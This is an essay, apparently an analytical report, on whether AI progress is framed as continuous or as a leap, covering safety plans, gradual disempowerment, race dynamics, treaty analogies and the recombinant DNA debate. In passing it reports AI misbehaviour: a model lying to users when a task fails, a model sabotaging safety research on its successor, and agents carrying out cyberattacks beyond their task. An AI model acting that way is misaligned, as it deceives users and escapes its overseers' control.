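Suppose a company finds that its model lies to users when it can't finish a task. If the next model is only slightly more capable, the company can repair the fault, check whether the repair still works on the new model and adjust it. Testing, monitoring and repair after release are a sensible plan in that case, and OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on progress being this gradual. If the next model is far more capable, the repair may fail in a way nobody has seen before, when failure would do the most damage. Before training that model, the company would need either a theory of what keeps a model honest at any level of ability or strong safeguards. If it had neither, it would do better not to train the model.

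Google DeepMind's safety plan takes the first approach and explains why unusually clearly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "approximate continuity" among their five core assumptions. They expect general ability to rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase, but they don't assume it will rise smoothly over time. If AI began to do AI research, many years' worth of progress could arrive in one year without violating the assumption, as long as research effort had grown to match.

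This assumption lets DeepMind test its methods on each generation of models and find its mistakes as it goes. The methods also need to work only on models that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not on an arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues concede that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to making all human work obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem.

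They can tolerate smaller surprises if these are rare, affect only a narrow skill and don't take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step. Mythos Preview's hacking ability arguably meets the last condition, since even the later version finished the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack in only six of ten attempts. Shah and colleagues reason that the worst harms require complex plans, which only a reliable model can carry out. But the condition may be too lenient, because a criminal who can attack ten companies may need to succeed only once.

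The evidence that general ability improves continuously is fairly good. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Performance on single tasks is harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, and the two they describe both involved about ten times more training compute. They also acknowledge a weakness in the argument that better scoring makes such jumps disappear, because researchers often find the smoother score only after the jump, and users care about whether the model can do the task.

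A new way of building AI could make the assumption false. The plan expects companies to keep relying on learning and search with growing amounts of computing power, and if they switched to something else, DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. Shah and colleagues think it unlikely that reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once, but they take the possibility seriously. Someone outside the laboratory could also discover a technique that made released models much more capable, which could suddenly give huge numbers of people abilities that no company had tested for safety.

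Self-improving AI would strain the plan even if the assumption held. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency would also double the research effort, which would lead to *r* further doublings. Progress would therefore keep accelerating if *r* were above 1 and slow down if below 1. The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Runaway progress is therefore possible but far from established.

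DeepMind's answer is to have AI do more of the safety work too, so that safety research speeds up along with everything else. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a model with bad goals could sabotage the research meant to make its successor safe, and that people might struggle to check work that is so new.

Most published safety research suits a future in which AI advances incrementally. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as AI safety. About 35% of these were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 19% were on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% were on training models to behave well. Only 37 papers, or 1.7%, were on the underlying theory of agents and alignment.

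These figures don't show that researchers believe in continuity, because it is easier to experiment on a model that exists than to prove something about one that doesn't, and theorists often publish outside conferences. Conference papers also leave out much of what companies do. Silva found a total of only 28 papers on AI control, scheming, biological risk and tests for dangerous capabilities, but companies run many such tests themselves and publish the results in system cards.

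### Which dangers need no leap?

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. In a decisive catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, a sudden event does the damage. An accumulative one starts with smaller disruptions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how these disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a critical event triggers a catastrophe".

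In a hypothetical country, AI-written fraud has made people distrust their banks, automated hacking has made the electricity supply unreliable, and job losses have reduced tax revenue. The country survives each of these, but then collapses because of a severe winter storm that it would have coped with ten years earlier. An inquiry might well blame the storm, even though the danger had been growing all that time.

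*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that needs neither a hostile AI nor any single transformative advance. Governments and companies currently need people to work, pay taxes and buy things, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI takes over more of this work, that reason weakens. People could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state until they could no longer get it back. Christiano's slow catastrophe, by contrast, depends on AI systems that pursue slightly wrong goals.

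A safety policy designed around sudden events can miss gradual harm. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish generally require action when a model crosses a threshold in a dangerous ability, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. A thousand companies could replace their staff with models that never cross one of those thresholds. There would also be no incident to report, because each company would have done something legal and probably profitable.

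There would also be no obvious time to intervene. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the idea of AI causing human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected people to switch the computers off, though he has since become more worried. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a fuller version of this argument, in which an AI takeover would first require a fully automated economy, and people could stop before building one. That is reassuring if full automation requires a single decision, but people who automate one job at a time may notice every step without finding any worth refusing.

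Expecting continuous progress doesn't guarantee that anyone will study these dangers. DeepMind's plan assumes continuity and still leaves out "structural risks", the harms that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one AI system. Shah and colleagues explain that such harms often call for new institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. That is a fair reason for DeepMind to concentrate on other risks, but it leaves structural risks to governments and universities.

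*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption would give people time to adapt, perhaps by taxing automated businesses or reserving some decisions for humans. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against a danger this slow. One possible sign is the share of world output paid to workers, which is now more than half. If it stayed that high while AI did much more of the work, gradual disempowerment would look less likely.

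### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an Intercept article, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because the public was turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lennard argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that people already knew about.

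This may well be true of some executives, but Lennard's own examples suggest it wasn't working on the public. AI executives had been warning of extinction for years, and opposition to data centres grew anyway.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested the effect on the public directly. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

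The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms, those who had read about it should have given present harms lower ratings than the control group did.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
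| AI's capability to cause them | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | +0.14 on a 10-point scale | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
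| Impact | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

A small *P* means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *P* is below 0.05. Six of the seven estimates are increases, but only one is significant. The one decrease narrowly misses significance, so there is a hint of distraction in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi tested the question again in a larger third experiment and didn't find the decrease.

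The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in every group still considered present harms more likely.

People in the experiments read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so we don't know what years of such news would do. They could also rate every danger as more worrying, whereas a legislature has limited time to deal with them. Hoes worded the finding carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The headlines were about catastrophe, which can be gradual, so the experiments can't show whether describing AI progress as a leap has a different effect.

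A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and political agendas. To find that out, we have to look at what legislators, journalists, researchers and donors do.

Legislators don't seem to have been distracted. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so isn't neutral, but these examples are easy to check. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

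American state governments have paid even less attention to takeover. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by 18 state AI committees with research papers on AI risk. None of the committees discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, although 48% of the papers did. Unfair discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports and almost the same share of the papers. But the committees also neglected slower dangers. Only one discussed people losing their agency, compared with a third of the papers, and only three discussed AI concentrating power.

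News coverage follows a similar pattern. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focused more than academics on tangible effects on society, such as misinformation, misuse and economic harm. Talk of extinction could still be a distraction, since newsrooms might have covered those harms even more without it.

Papers on AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Ethics stayed at 5–7% of all the papers in Silva's count while safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, so safety's growth didn't shrink ethics' share overall. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, though, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. The balance between the two fields matters because only 11% of safety papers mention a harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

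Silva, a critic of the AI safety movement, sees this as evidence that the field ignores harm to Black communities in particular. The count supports that criticism, since none of the 2,182 safety abstracts names those communities, but it doesn't show that safety research took people away from ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that the two fields barely mix, so few researchers may have switched. New students could still be choosing safety over ethics, which the counts wouldn't show.

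The difference in funding is much larger. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesswork, lists about $550 million in donations to AI safety in 2025 and projects about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 total would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten foundations would spend that sum over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on AI's effects on work, education, democracy, culture and security. The first grants from the group's shared fund came to $8 million, with another $10 million set aside for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

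The comparison is rough, because it sets most of one field's donors against a single coalition in the other, and some safety money goes to present harms. It shows that donors give far more to AI safety, but not that they moved the money from elsewhere. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety donors have been in the field for a long time, and few newcomers have given large sums. Most of the money therefore comes from people who already worried about catastrophe and might otherwise have funded something unrelated to AI.

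Some campaigners find that talk of extinction doesn't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such talk hasn't produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for campaign and policy organisations that want the public to act, so they have good reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe would do well to talk more about present harms.

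### Do plateaus make people complacent?

Attention can also fade when AI seems to stop improving. Leicht argued in August 2024 that a plateau would make politicians feel relieved and less willing to regulate, while companies pressed them to remove rules to restart progress. Politicians would also stop trusting people who had predicted rapid change, and might then ignore their later warnings, even good ones.

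Leicht gave no data, but there have been two partial tests in the last few years. The record on Epoch AI's index hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, but political interest in AI still grew. Biden issued his order that October, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November. Few politicians were following the benchmarks, and many had only recently discovered ChatGPT.

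The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 was the reverse case, in which people thought they saw a plateau when there wasn't one. David Sacks's response fits Leicht's prediction, but California's governor signed SB 53 in September. The bill was already well advanced, so its signing isn't a strong test of whether politicians had lost interest.

Complacency therefore seems to depend on whether people believe AI has stalled, which may have little to do with whether it has. Neither case shows what would happen if a real plateau lasted for years and everyone knew about it, the situation that worried Leicht most.

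A long plateau could also make the next advance more dangerous. The first chatbots' mistakes did limited harm because few people relied on them. During a plateau, businesses would keep building AI into their work. A new kind of model could then spread quickly through products they already used, and its early faults would affect many more people. The sudden spread of reasoning models through GPT-5 was a small example.

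Leicht proposed that governments hire experts and secure access to models instead of writing rules based on one forecast. Britain did some of this during the quiet year after GPT-4, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

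## Does either framing make AI seem inevitable?

Either framing can make advanced AI seem inevitable. When progress is described as steady, it can seem bound to continue whatever anyone decides, and when a leap is expected, it can seem that if one country or company refuses to pursue it, another will. But people have also cited steady progress as a reason to slow AI down, and an expected leap as a reason to forbid it. Psychologists have found that people view outcomes more favorably when they think those outcomes are coming, though nobody seems to have tested whether describing AI as a steady trend has that effect.

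### Moore's law and the smooth curve

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that the trend would continue for another ten years, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chips kept roughly to that pace for decades, and the forecast became known as Moore's law.

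Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, is not a law of physics, and Moore himself came to describe it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. To make a new generation of chips, a company needs lenses, chemicals and machines from many suppliers, all ready at about the same time. From the early 1990s, the American chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each future generation would need and when, and companies in Europe and Asia joined later that decade. Suppliers aimed for those dates, which helped the forecast come true. Chip makers also feared that rivals would keep to the schedule, so some tried to beat it.

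Moore's law was partly a discovery about what was possible and partly a plan for achieving it, but planning couldn't overcome every physical limit. Processor clock speeds stopped rising much around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot, and the industry ended its international roadmap in 2016.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's capabilities had shown a "smooth, unyielding increase" while the public's mood kept changing. The claim rests on *scaling laws*, which describe how AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders helped document these laws.

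A scaling law predicts what will happen if a company trains a bigger model, but not whether the company will train one. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points to a model's score. The gain in a given year is then ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which compute grew that year.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in score |
|---|---|
| Five times | 7 points |
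| Two times | 3 points |
| None | 0 points |

Every row follows the same scaling law and would plot as a straight line. The rows differ only in how much companies spend. In reality, better methods would keep raising scores for a while even if compute stopped growing, but companies pay for that research too.

The AI industry has no shared roadmap as detailed as the chip makers' roadmap, but forecasts still influence what it builds. A company that expects the trend to continue orders chips and electricity years ahead, and those orders help sustain the trend. Anthropic, for example, is both betting on the trend and contributing to it with its $750 billion of computing commitments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued more generally that money shapes how emerging technologies develop, and that regulation can change where the money is.

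Supporters of a trend may also redefine it so that it appears to continue. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood compared Amodei's description of progress, as smooth in the long run despite the ups and downs, to the way people had reinterpreted Moore's law "to ensure its survival". If supporters can change the measure whenever the trend falters, its long record is weaker evidence that it will continue.

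Companies that sell AI benefit when people forget that the curve of AI progress depends on spending. Customers who think everyone will soon use AI have a reason to buy now, and officials who think nobody can change its course have less reason to ask companies to justify what they build. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a paper on challenges to such narratives, notes that people often use "inevitability" to argue for adopting AI or preparing for speculative advances. It objects that these narratives make technology seem to advance independently of human interests.

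### From a leap to a race

If powerful AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage, a country that holds back may lose. Amodei's January essay makes this argument as well as the one about the smooth curve. In it, he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", a sentence that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted near the top of its report. He wrote that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to enforce an agreement with them, and called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

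American senators heard similar arguments. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses, mostly representing the technology industry, gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that participants used their accounts of AI's future to argue for some kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as anything from infeasible to anti-American. One senator concluded that a pause wasn't going to happen. The study is good evidence of who got to make these arguments, but it can't show whether the witnesses changed any senator's mind.

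Whether holding back is pointless depends on what winning would bring. Suppose two countries each choose to race or hold back, and the first country scores the outcomes as follows.

| First country's choice | Winning is safe, rival holds back | Winning is safe, rival races | Racing is dangerous, rival holds back | Racing is dangerous, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
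| Race | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

If winning is safe, the country does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. In the "dangerous" columns, every outcome in which either country races is worth two points less, because an AI disaster would hurt both. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival races too.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the dangerous case, holding back is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, on average, and racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should hold back too, but if someone persuades it that the chance is only 40%, it should race. Both countries could end up in a race that neither wanted because each had heard that the other was bound to race.

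These numbers are invented, and a real government would also worry about cheating and how large the danger is. But people who say that powerful AI could be catastrophic weaken their own case for racing, since winning is worth less if the winner may not survive. The rest of their case depends on whether rivals can trust and check each other.

### Slowing the curve and forbidding the leap

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

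Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's position changed less than the two quotations suggest. The January essay had already proposed a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but he had come to think that companies could slow down considerably if governments helped them coordinate. He also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, someone will build powerful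 AI, but people can choose how fast and how safely.

Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous and wrote, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, and he didn't want the industry to police itself. A company can benefit from describing the race as unstoppable while it is behind and from calling for a slowdown once it leads. Anthropic's position did improve during 2026, but that doesn't show why Amodei changed his mind, and the events he cited are a reasonable explanation.

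People who expect a leap can also reject inevitability. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for a ban on superintelligence because they think governments can prevent anyone from building it, and the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) nonetheless describes the account of AI given by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, as "explicitly fatalistic", because MIRI presents a choice between a drastic halt and annihilation.

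*The Stories We Govern By* finds a similar determinism in groups that disagree about almost everything else. The investor Marc Andreessen treats technology and free markets as the only route to prosperity. DAIR, a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, expects AI to entrench existing inequalities without a radical change of direction. Both treat the result of ignoring their advice as inevitable, which is a common way to make advice sound urgent.

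Narayanan and Kapoor show that a continuity framing can leave people in control. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that the idea of AI as a normal technology "rejects technological determinism", especially the notion that AI will decide its own future. One of their examples is the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move sharply.

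Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy could still encourage people to sit back, by appearing to give them plenty of time. But they present it as a median outcome, not a certainty, and want governments to prepare for other possibilities. Amodei saw a continuous but steep curve as a reason to hurry. His June essay on policy compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and argued that they would have to move much faster.

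### Do people accept what they think is certain?

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a short survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California, conducted in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. Participants read that experts with an excellent record had predicted the result, which ranged across five versions of the survey from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how desirable each man's victory would be.

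Republicans liked the idea of a Bush presidency more when his victory looked more likely, and the same was true of a Gore presidency. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. Their ratings of Bush rose with his chances, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no clear pattern.

Kay and colleagues then told 203 Stanford students that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. Some read about a very large change, others about a very small one. Students found a large increase less objectionable when it was more likely, and a large cut less attractive when it was less likely. For small changes, likelihood had no such effect. So people adjusted their wishes to their expectations only when they had something at stake, and even then they preferred cuts to increases.

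*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three studies of what happens when an expected change becomes real, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more positive about it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers reported how much they smoked in places where a new law would soon forbid it. When Laurin asked again after the law took effect, they gave lower figures for the same earlier period, as if to make the ban matter less to them. Smokers asked again just before the law took effect did not lower their figures.

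Laurin also surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. This seemed to happen because the presidency felt more real.

These studies make it plausible that telling people AI is inevitable would make some of them like it more. Laurin's results suggest that AI tools people already use may benefit more from this than a predicted superintelligence, which still feels hypothetical. But an election has a date and a known set of outcomes, while "advanced AI" could mean almost anything. The effect also varies. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that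 attitudes shifted less after its same-sex marriage decision. Other psychological theories predict that people will want something more as it becomes less attainable, so talk of inevitability could also provoke resistance.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that AI would transform the economy, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs, but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. The experiment varied when AI would arrive and didn't test whether people thought anyone could stop it.

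AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes experiments in Britain and the United States that compared a future in which AI replaces workers with one in which it creates jobs. People who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage in politics over AI. The two futures differed in how bad they were, not how certain, so the results don't show that a sense of inevitability caused this apparent resignation.

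No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of a continuity framing on whether AI seems inevitable. Researchers could show all participants the same chart of AI progress, then tell half that the trend has continued for a decade and the other half that it continues only while companies choose to pay for it. They could then ask both groups whether a government could slow AI progress, and whether it should.

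Other work on resignation is only suggestive. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* that "AI resignation" among adolescents weakens their belief that they can act, and so protects the systems that caused it. Their argument is mainly theoretical and isn't evidence of how common the feeling is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI differently.

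### Can rivals hold back?

The race story is accurate in some important ways. AI companies are close together, so a company that stops alone will soon lose its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

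But there are signs that the competitors would accept limits. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give the two countries some practice in cooperating, though it wouldn't limit what either builds. The public may be readier than governments to accept limits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

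Countries and scientists have held back from other technologies, with mixed results.

| Technology | Restraint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | In 1974 leading scientists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments | The pause held until scientists agreed on safety rules the following year |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |
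| Human cloning | Many countries banned the cloning of babies after the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997 | Nobody is known to have cloned a baby |
| Blinding laser weapons | A 1995 agreement banned them before armies had used them widely | The ban has largely held |
| Nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty tried to stop their spread | Nine countries have them, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared in 1963 |

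These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but most involved technologies that were easier to give up than AI. Cloning babies was unlikely to be worth trillions of dollars, and armies that gave up blinding lasers had plenty of other weapons. The Soviet programme supports Amodei's worry about enforcement, because the 1972 treaty had no inspection system.

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, since countries wanted them badly and could gain a lot by cheating. Inspectors could look for the rare materials and large facilities needed to make a bomb. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could look for those. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model can run it on far fewer chips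 than it took to train. So inspections would get harder the longer governments waited.

The nuclear treaty also let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. An AI agreement built the same way would slow the race and protect whoever was ahead when the agreement began.

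## What happened when earlier technologies were framed both ways?

People have often called a technology new when they wanted a patent, a sale or a bigger budget, and familiar when they wanted to avoid a restriction. Both descriptions can be accurate, as they can with AI. Those who called gene splicing and food from genetically modified crops familiar turned out to be largely right. The same claim about one part of the Boeing 737 MAX was wrong, and people died as a result. Most of the world rejected the claim when it was made about nuclear weapons.

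### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a simple way to move genes between species. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points and leaves ends that stick to other DNA cut by the same enzyme. This let them join genes to a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, and they put this "recombinant" DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so some biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

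In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Cohen and Boyer signed the request. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could restart.

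*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) based its precautions partly on how new a combination of genes was. If the bacteria already exchanged genes in nature, researchers could usually work in an ordinary laboratory, where the main rules were to wear a coat and not to eat, drink or smoke. If the species didn't ordinarily exchange genes, the experiment would produce "novel biotypes" and needed stricter precautions. The most dangerous permitted work required airlocks and showers, and scientists were to put off a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for toxins. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

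Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) says that four or five people, including Cohen, voted against the statement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that for some experiments, researchers had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

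By 1977 some legislators wanted binding law, and critics complained that the guidelines didn't cover privately funded research. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill that seemed likely to create a national commission like the ones for atomic energy, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Cohen campaigned against the bill by framing the research as incremental. In *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA* (2009), he recalls telling critics that people had been altering evolution since they first planted crops and domesticated animals.

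Cohen also designed an experiment to show that bacteria could do their own gene splicing. He and a colleague, Shing Chang, used a plasmid in which half of an antibiotic-resistance gene faced the wrong way, so the gene didn't work. If an enzyme inside a living bacterium cut out that half, and the bacterium rejoined it the right way round, the bacterium would survive the antibiotic, and some bacteria did survive.

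Before the paper appeared, Cohen sent it to the director of the NIH and to one of Kennedy's aides. Kennedy postponed his bill in September 1977 and, by Cohen's account, publicly gave the new evidence as a reason. The experiment probably helped stop the bill, but it wasn't the only obstacle. Xconomy attributes the legislation's eventual failure in the House of Representatives partly to hostility between two committee chairs.

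The microbiologist Richard Novick reportedly objected that Cohen's conditions were too artificial to occur in nature. Cohen replied that he had designed the experiment to detect a rare event, and had claimed only that it could happen, not that it was common. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it makes the experiment a poor argument about safety. Natural processes can be dangerous, and we can learn little from a bacterium that rearranges its own plasmid about one that receives genes from a cancer virus.

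Laboratory experience was better evidence. Most foreign genes made bacteria less able to survive, so the modified strains were unlikely to spread. Berg and other signers of the 1974 letter tried to write a second letter to say their views had changed, but they couldn't agree on whether to call the original fears mistaken.

Stanford had meanwhile claimed that Cohen and Boyer's method was new. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the university applied for a patent on it in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the call for a pause. A Stanford official noted concern about how this would look to scientists whom the university was advising to "go slow". The patent claim and Cohen's later argument are compatible, since a way of splicing genes deliberately can be new even if bacteria occasionally do something similar by accident. But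 Stanford gained from the patent claim and Cohen's laboratory from his later argument, and few people outside the field would have heard both.

The rules also left a loophole for artificial genes. They were strictest for natural genes from animals and viruses, because natural DNA might contain something harmful that nobody had noticed. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided them by building an insulin gene from chemicals. The loophole made some sense as safety policy, since the chemists knew exactly what was in their gene, but it also gave Genentech an advantage over rivals trying to clone the natural one.

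Congress passed no law on the research, and the NIH didn't substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. Scientists later judged the dangers minimal, so the continuity framing held up well. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the dispute, warns against using that later judgment to condemn the 1975 Asilomar conference, because nobody there could have known the dangers were minimal.

Campaigners for a pause in AI often cite Asilomar, but biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI. Biologists could weaken a bacterium so that it would die outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how to make an AI model that stops working if it is stolen. People who wanted to reassure the public could also point out that bacteria had exchanged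 genes for billions of years, and AI has no comparable history.

### Genetically modified crops

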